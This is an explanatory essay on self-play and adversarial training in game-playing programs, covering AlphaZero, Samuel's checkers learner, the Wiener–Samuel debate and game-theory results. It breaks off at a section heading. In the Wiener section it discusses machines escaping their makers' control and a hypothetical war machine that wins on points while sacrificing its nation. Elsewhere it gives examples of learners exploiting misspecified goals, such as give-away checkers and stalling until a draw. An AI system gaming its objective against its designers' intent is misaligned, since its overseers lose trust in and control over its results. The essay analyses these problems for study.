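# Self-play and adversarial training as sources of unplanned behaviour, from Samuel's checkers player to modern game agents

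## How a program learns by playing against itself

Self-play is a way of training a program, usually one that plays a game, by making it play against copies of itself. The program starts with little or no skill. It plays a large number of games, changes its way of playing a little in the light of who won, and plays again, and because the opponent is the same program, the opponent changes too. Arthur Samuel of IBM trained a checkers player along these lines in the 1950s, and the company DeepMind used self-play in the programs that overtook the best human players of Go. In adversarial training, a close relative, the learner faces opponents that somebody has optimised to beat it. (Training on deliberately altered inputs, such as images with a few changed pixels, goes by the same name but is a different practice.)

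Programs trained in either way often do things that nobody programmed them to do. The explanation starts with what a game-playing program needs before it can learn anything.

### Looking ahead and keeping score

A game here is a set of rules that fix the possible positions, the legal moves in each, and the score at the end. Most of the relevant games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A policy is the rule a player uses to pick its next move based on what it can observe. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave an example of a very bad policy for chess, which is to number the legal moves and always play the first.

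Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed why a program cannot choose its moves by calculating every possible game. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one of these lines every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move. The program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Shannon's function counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. He called the last two weights rough estimates.

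Minimax is the rule for combining these scores. Shannon's example has three moves for White and three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. The worst reply to White's first option leaves a score of +1, to the second −7 and to the third −6, so White plays the first. A longer search alternates in the same way, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White does. The scores mean little in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for only one move, so Shannon wanted the search to continue until the position was quiet.

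*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes minimax as a sort of self-play, because the program uses the same algorithm for both players when it searches for a move. But the program learns nothing from this search, and it will continue to value a queen at the 9 points Shannon chose.

Reinforcement learning removes most or all of the hand-written numbers. The learner tries actions, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more reward. The reward is a number that training is meant to maximise. In chess the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward during the game. Designers leave out points for captures because a program that earned them could learn to capture pieces and lose the game. With this sparse reward, the evaluation function becomes an estimate of the final result, which the program makes from its own games. It can learn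 the value of a queen only from how having one affects who wins.

### One turn of the loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a large formula with adjustable settings called parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a number v that predicts the final result. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

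Two copies then play a game. Before every move, the program runs a look-ahead search, which explores moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good forecasts, and moves that it has seldom tried. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, which are normally better than the network's first guess because they take later moves into account. The program picks a move from π, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.

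Now comes the learning. The program adjusts its parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

over the positions it has just seen. The first term is the error of the forecast. If the network gave White a v of 0.2 in some position and White went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the adjustment pushes v upwards for that position and others like it. The second term shrinks as the network's first guesses come to resemble the conclusions of the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing large. Then the next games begin, with the adjusted network on both sides of the board. A better network makes for a better search, a better search supplies better examples to learn from, and the opponent has improved by exactly as much as the learner.

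According to Plaat, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, in rounds of 25,000 games, with 1,600 simulated lines of play per move. A new version took over generating games only if it beat the best earlier version by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped that test for AlphaZero and used the latest parameters.

Self-play can work without search or a board. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies, some four-legged and some human-shaped, to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. Their method plays many bouts and then makes the actions that preceded good results more probable. In most board games, including chess, two players moving at random will sometimes produce a winner, but a human-shaped body that twitches its joints at random almost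 never kicks a ball past a goalkeeper, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore rewarded the agents at first for basics such as standing up and moving forward, and reduced that reward to zero over the first 10 to 15% of training, after which only the result of the contest counted.

### Why the practice stays at the right level

A learner gets little from an opponent it always beats or always loses to, because the reward is the same whatever it tries. If it wins with probability x, the variance of the result is proportional to x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and about 0.01 when x is 0.99. A change in play is most likely to show up in the score when the match is even, and a copy of the learner is automatically an even match. Bansal and colleagues call this a "perfect curriculum", since an opponent of comparable strength offers the right challenge to both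 weak and strong agents.

Plaat uses the same idea to explain why AlphaGo Zero trained faster than AlphaGo. AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, took weeks or months to train, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, took days. In his explanation, a program that starts as a beginner and plays itself meets easy problems first and harder ones later, whereas a database of expert games presents problems of every difficulty at once. This ordering probably accounts for part of the difference, but the programs also differed in other ways (AlphaGo had three networks and AlphaGo Zero had one), so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

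A second benefit of self-play, which bears more directly on unplanned behaviour, is that the game gets harder as the other player improves. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the aim is to surround as much of the 19 by 19 board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge with them, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The rules hardly change, so the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

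Leibo and colleagues called this an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners generate for one another as they adapt. When one player finds a good strategy, the best reply changes. The other player learns that reply, which gives the first a new problem. The designers don't write these problems, so they can't review them beforehand.

The sequence of challenges that self-play generates, called an autocurriculum, does not always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that settles on rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which teaches the learner to play scissors, which brings the opponent back to rock. Leibo and colleagues describe such an autocurriculum as endlessly chasing its own tail. In games with few strategies, they expect the process to approach an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In games as large as Go and chess,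 it seems to keep producing new strategies. Even in these games, a learner can cycle through old strategies if it forgets how to beat them, so designers need to choose its opponents carefully.

### Whom the learner plays

The simplest opponent is the program's current copy, which is what AlphaZero used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, judge that this works well in games where strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but can produce cycles where it is not. An even match is certain only when the same network plays both sides. When Bansal and colleagues trained agents in pairs, with each facing only the latest version of the other, one pulled ahead early and its partner never recovered.

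To remedy this, they drew opponents at random from past copies, which made training steadier and the policies sturdier. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against the newest parameters and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). OpenAI's stated reason for including older versions was to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of tricks to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle other opponents.

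Most past copies of the learner are weak, and *MAESTRO* (2023) notes that drawing uniformly from all of them can waste many games on opponents that the learner beats easily. One answer is to weight the draw by how often the learner wins. Suppose it beats three old versions 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Weighting each version by its chance of beating the learner sends 7% of games to the weakest, 33% to the middle one and 60% to the strongest. Weighting by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate, sends 58% to the middle one and 21% to each of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe both weightings, the first of which favours the hardest opponents and the second the most evenly matched.

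Population training uses many learners at once, so that each learner's opponents include some with a different training history. Separately trained agents may lack the blind spots that copies of one learner tend to share. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a version in which every agent learns separately but draws its opponents from a shared pool, preferring those of similar skill. The pool drops poor performers and adds modified versions of the rest.

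A dedicated adversary is trained only to beat one particular player. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that self-play alone had not been enough to produce a strong StarCraft player, and describes the league in which DeepMind's program AlphaStar trained. Some agents in the league tried to beat everyone, while others tried only to beat the main agent, exposing weaknesses that it could then repair. An adversary of this kind may be hopeless against every other player, because its reward depends only on its results against its target.

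*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, found that authors use "self-play" in different senses, sometimes for single-player problems with no opponent. Here, "self-play" means training with current or earlier copies of the learner, and "adversarial training" means training with opponents optimised against the learner, though a league like AlphaStar's uses both.

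### Three meanings of "unplanned"

People who call a behaviour unplanned may mean that nobody wrote it down, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody wanted it. A small invented game helps show how a behaviour can be unplanned in one of these senses but not another.

Gate Race is an imaginary game played on a board seven squares by seven, where a wall with one gap runs across the middle row. Each player has one token, which starts on their own edge. On every turn the player must move it one square forwards, backwards or sideways, and the two tokens may not share a square. The first player to reach the far edge gets +1 and the other gets −1. If neither has reached it after sixty moves, the game is a draw and both get 0. The designer writes these rules, starts two copies of the program playing each other, and does not intervene after that.

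By morning the tokens race for the gap and block each other there. Nobody wrote blocking into the program, so the behaviour is unplanned in the first sense. But the designer added the wall specifically to produce it.

A week later one token has stopped racing. It waits two squares short of the gap, lets the other token enter, and then moves directly in front of it. The token in the gap has walls on both sides and an opponent ahead, and since every player has to move, it must back out. The waiting token follows it through and wins. This is a rather good tactic that the designer never thought of.

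Once both sides have learned the trick, entering first is a poor idea, and they may shuffle back and forth on their own halves until move sixty, because a draw scores 0 and a loss scores −1. The designer wanted a race instead of this stalling, but may well have foreseen it, since the risk of stalling is the usual reason for a move limit. If a programming error let a token step off the left side of the board and reappear on the right, and the learners came to rely on it, that behaviour would be unplanned in every sense.

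None of this involves a malfunction in the learning. The reward in Gate Race is the same for a win in ten moves as for a win in fifty-nine, and the same for a sprint as for an ambush. It defines success but not how to achieve it. Designers who care how a program wins have to add something to the reward, and even Bansal and colleagues did so in their penalty shoot-out. On top of the 1,000 points for a successful defence, they gave the goalkeeper 500 for having touched the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet at the end, because they found that this made the defending look more realistic. Those bonuses cover only two behaviours that someone thought to specify. How much of the behaviour that people want does a reward for winning determine without such additions, and where it determines nothing, what decides how the program plays?

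## Samuel's checkers player and the dispute it started

Arthur Samuel left an unusually full account of what he had to tell a learning program and what it learned on its own. He wrote his first checkers program for an IBM computer in 1952, finished a version that learned in 1955, and showed it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his methods, the test games and many failures. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited such checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control, and Samuel denied this in print the same year.

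### A score that corrects itself

The program chose its moves by minimax, the look-ahead method that Shannon had described for chess. It normally looked at least three moves ahead and went deeper when captures were pending, up to a limit of twenty. Its evaluation function, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial, was a sum of terms. Each term measured the difference between the two sides on one feature of the board, and a coefficient set how much that feature counted.

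One term, the piece advantage, compared the two sides' material, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel fixed this term himself. For the rest he drew up a list of 38 candidates, such as the number of squares a side could move to, the number of men it had near the centre, and the number of gaps between its pieces. Some of the 38 combined two simpler features. Only 16 were active at any time, with the other 22 in reserve. Samuel did not tell the program which features mattered, how much, or even whether a given feature helped or hurt the side that had it.

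The learning took place in games between two versions of the program, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. (Samuel had first tried to make the program learn while playing both sides, without much success.)

Samuel needed a way to check Alpha's scores during a game, but the only measure available was the polynomial he was trying to improve. He used the look-ahead, because a score that takes several future moves into account is usually more accurate than one based only on the current board. Alpha saved the score of each position it met and, at its next turn, compared it with the score that the look-ahead produced from later positions. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggests that the earlier position was better for Alpha than its score implied, so the terms that had counted in Alpha's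 favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it less. A negative delta suggests the reverse.

This example of an update uses invented numbers and only two terms. Mobility has a coefficient of 4 and centre control a coefficient of 1. Alpha is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 3 on centre control, so the position scores 4 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 5. At Alpha's next turn the look-ahead returns 9, so delta is +4. Mobility's contribution to the score (+8) has the same sign as delta, while centre control's (−3) has the opposite sign.

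The program adjusts the coefficients indirectly, through a running correlation for each term. This correlation lies between −1 and +1 and records how well the sign of the term's contribution has matched the sign of delta. After a match the correlation C rises by (1 − C)/N, and after a mismatch it falls by (1 + C)/N, where N starts at 16 and grows with use to at most 256. With N at 16, a match raises mobility's correlation from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.60/16 = 0.4375, and a mismatch lowers centre control's from 0.20 to 0.20 − 1.20/16 = 0.125. The ratio between the two correlations rises from 2 to 3.5.

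Samuel's rule converts a ratio of at least n but less than n + 1 into coefficients that differ by a factor of 2^n. Mobility now counts 8 times as much as centre control, up from 4 times. The largest coefficient stays at a fixed maximum, here 4, so the coefficient for centre control drops to ½. With these coefficients the old position would have scored 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, which is closer to 9.

After each move the program also put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

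The program used the result of each game only after play stopped. If Alpha had won or was ahead, Beta received Alpha's polynomial. If Beta had won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks usually brought what Samuel called a "fairly drastic and arbitrary change", in which the program set the coefficient of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel wanted such a large change because a learner that makes only small adjustments can get stuck at weights that no small adjustment improves, even though very different weights would be better. Wins and losses determined these changes to Beta and Alpha, while the move-by-move learning aimed to make Alpha's earlier scores agree with its later ones.

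### The test games

Samuel started the first series with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. His figures for each group of seven games show how uneven the progress was:

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list of weights | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
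| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching a better-than-average player |

Alpha lost five of the last seven games even though its play was at its best, probably because Beta had adopted the polynomials Alpha had been winning with. Scores against a copy are a poor measure of a program's progress because the copy improves too.

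The weights kept changing throughout. At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some time, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign, reversing their effect. Samuel concluded that the learning worked surprisingly fast but was "quite erratic and none too stable".

One of Samuel's four main repairs dealt with bad play by the opponent, which had frequently misled the program. When an opponent blundered, Alpha's position improved and delta came out positive, so Alpha gave more weight to whatever features its position had at that moment, even if they had nothing to do with the blunder. Samuel made the program respond less to positive deltas by adjusting only the terms whose sign was opposite to that of the total score. In the invented example, the program would have adjusted the correlation for centre control but not for mobility.

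The program had also been introducing new terms too quickly, and they took leading positions on thin evidence, so Samuel cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32. The program also ignored any delta below a minimum, so it credited the position that allowed a spectacular move instead of the quiet positions that had prepared it. Samuel had the program extend the comparison back over more moves until delta passed the minimum, then apply the correction to the earlier position. He also had it do a short look-ahead before scoring that earlier position. Finally, since Alpha could win a single game by luck, he had Beta adopt Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

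In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the learning looked much more stable. Samuel warned that the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Beta now adopted Alpha's improvements less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the adoption procedure in some games. So Alpha probably faced a weaker opponent than in the first series, which would explain some of its better record.

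### Play that nobody had written

This process, rather than a programmer, set the weights. After 42 games of the second series, four of the five terms with the largest weights were combinations of two features, such as mobility together with centre control. The program had discarded other terms, including total mobility on its own, which Shannon had included in his formula for chess.

The style of play was also unusual. Samuel could compare it with an earlier version that learned by rote. That version stored positions from its games, along with scores computed by looking ahead, and consulted them later. It used a fixed four-term polynomial. It built a library of about 53,000 positions by playing against itself and many people, including several checkers masters, and by following published games. It soon imitated master play in the opening and avoided most of the obvious traps in the end game,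 but its middle game hardly improved.

The version with adjustable weights had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Samuel reported that it "has never learned to play in a conventional manner". Its openings tended to be weak, but its middle game was good, and it usually won quickly once it was ahead in pieces. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, although two kings can beat one from nearly every position.

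According to Samuel, adjusting the weights helps most when a move has consequences soon, and storing positions helps most when the consequences come late or the situation calls for a special technique. Chasing a lone king takes a series of moves with no capture until the end, so delta presumably provided little information along the way.

Samuel wanted the good middle game and did not want the failure with two kings. The weak openings were partly his own choice. He had consistently refused to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, because he was studying learning and wanted the play to improve only that way. Nothing in the program favoured or discouraged its unconventional style. Samuel could have pushed it towards the moves of masters, and in later work he did so by adjusting the weights to match published games.

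### What Samuel had to supply

According to Samuel, the program needed only the rules, an incomplete list of possibly relevant features, and "a sense of direction". The sense of direction solved a problem he had met with rote learning. Suppose the program has two kings against one and has stored nearly every such position as a win. Every move it considers leads to another position marked as a win. Only one move may lead directly to victory, but the program has no basis for choosing it, so it can wander among winning positions without ever winning. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the magnitude of a score for each move between the current position and the one scored. The program then chose quicker wins over slower ones and delayed losses. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked such a rule. Gate Race has the same problem, since a quick win earns no more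 than a slow one.

Samuel also had to supply the piece advantage. The game ends when one side cannot move, which is usually too far off for the look-ahead to reach. He therefore needed a nearer goal, and the obvious one was having more pieces than the opponent. He chose the sign of this term, which he described as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he reversed it, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning could only make it better at giving them away. He reported no games of this kind, but the prediction fits the way the program learned. The other terms gained weight by predicting changes in the score, so with the sign reversed, the features that predicted lost pieces would have gained weight.

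Samuel argued in the 1959 paper that the better a position's score agrees with the scores of the positions that follow it, the better the play will be. In footnote 18, he called this argument a logical fallacy, because the program could keep only terms that never change. His example was a term that counts the squares on the checkerboard. With only such terms, delta, the difference between the earlier and later scores, would always be zero. The program would satisfy its learning rule perfectly but be unable to distinguish a won position from a lost one. Samuel's safeguard was again to force the program to include the piece advantage, which changes whenever a player captures a piece.

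The list of terms limited the program in a different way, since it could weigh only what Samuel had thought to include. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), named the lack of an effective way to generate new terms as one of the program's most glaring defects, and the only one of five on which he had made no progress. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not put their knowledge into words that he could use. (Programs that learn without hand-made terms came much later.)

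### How strong it was

People have often described the program as far stronger than it was. A University of Texas course page, *Samuel's Checkers Program*, still places its play at championship level in 1959, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a popular introduction, describes it as undefeated for 15 years until a program from Duke University beat it in 1977. Samuel's own assessments in 1959 were much more modest. He rated the rote learner a better-than-average novice and the version with adjustable weights a better-than-average player, and he thought that with 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a program of this kind could learn to beat its author.

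The legend grew out of a single game in 1962, which the program won against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM presented Nealey as a former state champion and one of the best players in the country. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led development of the later checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer notes that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and never played in the premier events. The game was a draw until Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king for nothing. Nine moves later the program blundered, which should have allowed him to draw, but he missed the chance.

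Nealey won the six-game rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. In 1965 the program drew a hurried game against Walter Hellman, the world champion, but lost the four games of that match played by mail. In 1966 it played four games each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel wrote in 1967 that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

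In his 1967 paper Samuel replaced the polynomial with tables that recorded how features worked in combination, and he expected them to be vastly superior. He withdrew that judgement in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). The program had started well, but even players below master level had found its limitations and could steer it into lines where it played very badly. Researchers now train opponents to do the same thing. In the draft, Samuel also described the learning method as a whole as "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of any real merit in the procedure.

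### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener of MIT had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the dangers of machines that learn, and *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His main example was IBM's checkers programs. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play they were markedly better than their programmer, and that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. People who had played against them found them original both in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

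Wiener then turned to nuclear war, where a machine would have to learn from a war game because nobody could train it on a series of real wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine would probably find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including the nation's survival. He thought the machine's speed made this worse, because operators can stop a machine only if they find out in time that it is going wrong. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is the one they want.

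Samuel answered in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, believes in magic or thinks the human will is an illusion.

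Samuel's 1959 paper supports Wiener on the weights, which Samuel left for the program to find and which changed in ways he had not arranged. It gives less support on unforeseen tactics. Samuel described a general style and several faults, but no particular manoeuvre that surprised him, so on this point Wiener was relying on what players had told him.

"Escape from control" is an overstatement if control means the ability to intervene. Samuel could halt the learning, return the program to an earlier state by hand, or rewrite its rules, and between the two series he rewrote several of them. What he lacked was the ability to predict the program's play. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, put the point more carefully. A designer has in one sense built in everything a machine does, he granted, but need not have foreseen all of its new habits, for otherwise he would have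 no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period Samuel's machine had beaten Samuel rather consistently. (Wiener added that Samuel was no expert, and that with some instruction and practice he had learned to beat it.)

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a program can defeat its author without having learned anything, just by searching further ahead than he can. Samuel noted that his program played a fairly interesting game even with the learning switched off. Losing to it shows that he could not anticipate its moves. The instability of the weights and the failure with two kings are better evidence of habits he had not foreseen, because they came from the learning.

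Wiener thought that checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off an opponent in the end game because most of them used the same strategy at every stage, although the task changes when few pieces remain. His explanation fits Samuel's version with adjustable weights, which used one polynomial for the whole game. In 1967 Samuel himself listed the program's inability to change its mode of play with the situation as one of its defects. But the explanation does not fit the rote learner, which could usually win when it had a piece advantage.

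The war machine was hypothetical, and nothing in checkers could confirm it, but the reasoning is the same as in the give-away passage. In both cases a person specifies the wrong goal, the learning works, and the machine gets steadily better at something nobody wants. Samuel had published this point ten months before Wiener's article appeared.

Samuel's refutation holds for the parts of the program that he wrote. He supplied the rules of checkers, the sign of the piece advantage and the procedure for adjusting weights, and every weight followed from these and from the games played. His own footnote weakens the rest of the claim. If the program had learned to count squares, it would have been following his rules exactly, yet nobody would call counting squares a subsidiary intention of Samuel's. The lessons that Alpha drew from its opponents' blunders also followed from his rules, but he regarded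 them as a defect and changed the rules to remove them. If "derived from" covers every consequence of a rule, whether or not the programmer would have approved of it, the claim is true of any computer program and gives no reassurance about what a learning program will do.

Samuel was surely right that his own machine had no will, but much of Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having one. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener used as an illustration, the enchanted broom nearly drowns the boy by carrying water exactly as he told it to. Wiener did invite Samuel's objection elsewhere in the article by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves and writing of machines coming to dominate people.

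Samuel did not change his mind about the article. In March 1981 he sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later writing, including the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, though Wiener had not lived to see it. In another version of the comments, he objected to people who blame the computer for human failings.

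Samuel endorsed one passage by Wiener on the dangers of machines. In 1952 Wiener had written that these dangers did not come from an independent will, and that the machine was merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel commented that computers had become far more complex since then, but that the conclusion was still valid. Wiener's conclusion also describes his war machine of 1960 fairly well. That machine has no will of its own, and it destroys the country because the people who wrote the rules for victory left out the country's survival.

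## What the mathematics of games says winning does and does not fix

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about how much of a machine's play is already contained in the instructions people give it. Mathematicians can answer a version of that question exactly for small games. They list every strategy and payoff, then work out which strategies no opponent can beat. Often there are many such strategies, but sometimes there is only one, and it can include behaviour not described in the rules.

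### Safe play

A two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies can be written as a table A. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses. In rock-paper-scissors the entries are +1, 0 and −1, and a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who finds out what it is, so good players randomise. If p lists the probabilities of the rows and q those of the columns, the row player wins pᵀAq on average, which is the sum of the entries, each weighted by its probability.

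Suppose the row player has to announce p in advance. The column player will choose the most damaging reply, so the row player can count on max_p min_q pᵀAq and no more. If the column player has to announce q first, the row player can count on min_q max_p pᵀAq. One would expect this to be larger, since the row player now knows what is coming. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal:

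max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. Shannon's minimax search applies the same idea to chess, where both players see the whole board and neither needs to randomise.

Two strategies p\* and q\* form an equilibrium if

pᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq for every p and q.

The left-hand inequality means that the row player cannot gain by changing p\* alone, and the right-hand inequality means the same for the column player and q\*. Because the middle term equals v, the right-hand inequality also guarantees that a row player who uses p\* wins at least v on average against any opponent, including one who knows p\* in advance.

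Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability of p = v − min_q pᵀAq

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) average this figure over the players. For two players, the average is half the difference max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (Aᵀp)_j, which researchers can compute without knowing the game's value, v.

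An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Against someone who always plays rock, this strategy breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round. But a player who switches to paper every round gives up that safety and has an exploitability of 1.

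### Self-play that goes nowhere

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when self-play makes a learner stronger. If φ(v, w) is the result agent v gets against agent w, a game is transitive when each agent v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). Self-play works in a transitive game because a change that helps against one opponent helps equally against all of them. A game is cyclic when every agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, so its wins against some are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games are purely one or the other.

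Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. In the simplest form of self-play, each generation trains only until it beats the one before:

| Generation | Plays | Against the previous generation | Against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | paper | wins | – | 1 |
| 3 | scissors | wins | loses | 1 |
| 4 | rock | wins | loses | 1 |
| 5 | paper | wins | loses | 1 |

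Somebody who watched only the third column would see a perfect record of improvement.

The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues has the same fault, but with infinitely many strategies. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v's score against agent w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the first agent is at (1, 0). Against it, an agent v scores −v₂, so the best reply is (0, −1). The best reply to that is (−1, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 0) again. A learner that takes small steps also circles, because the direction of fastest improvement against a copy of itself is always at right angles to the line from the centre.

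The agent at the centre draws with everybody, so nobody can exploit it. Three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the centre beat one another in a ring, like rock, paper and scissors, and an equal mixture of the three also draws with everybody, whether the circle is small or large. Exploitability is therefore zero for both mixtures, even though a player who can choose among three agents on a large circle can beat an opponent stuck at one point by much more than a player who has only three on a small one.

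### Averaging over past opponents

One remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best reply to those frequencies instead of to the latest move. In the following run of rock-paper-scissors, both players start with rock and stay with their current move when two replies are equally good, so they always make the same move as each other.

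| Latest run of moves | Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × paper | 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 × scissors | 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 9 × rock | 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 12 × paper | 31 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 15 × scissors | 46 | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 | 1 |

The players still cycle, more and more slowly, but the average of all their play approaches a third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches optimal play in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof doesn't cover the latest strategy, so someone who trains a program this way and keeps only the final version has no such guarantee.

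Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors the exploitability shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that no game is slower. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this with a game of ten strategies per player in which the rate is only t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that for every whole number k from 2 upwards there is a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies in which the rate is t^(−1/k), so there is no slowest rate of this kind. When k is 8, the game has 76 strategies, and cutting the exploitability to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many in rock-paper-scissors.

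Part of the trouble is that an average includes the bad play of the early rounds. Li and colleagues improved a related averaging method for games such as poker using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model rewrite program code and keeps the versions that score well. They judged that the most important change was leaving the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average. Without this change, exploitability was typically about a hundred times higher in games not used in the search. According to *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), DeepMind's AlphaStar trained partly by a variant of fictitious play named Prioritized Fictitious Self Play. However, a program for StarCraft has to learn its replies instead of calculating them.

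### Growing a population

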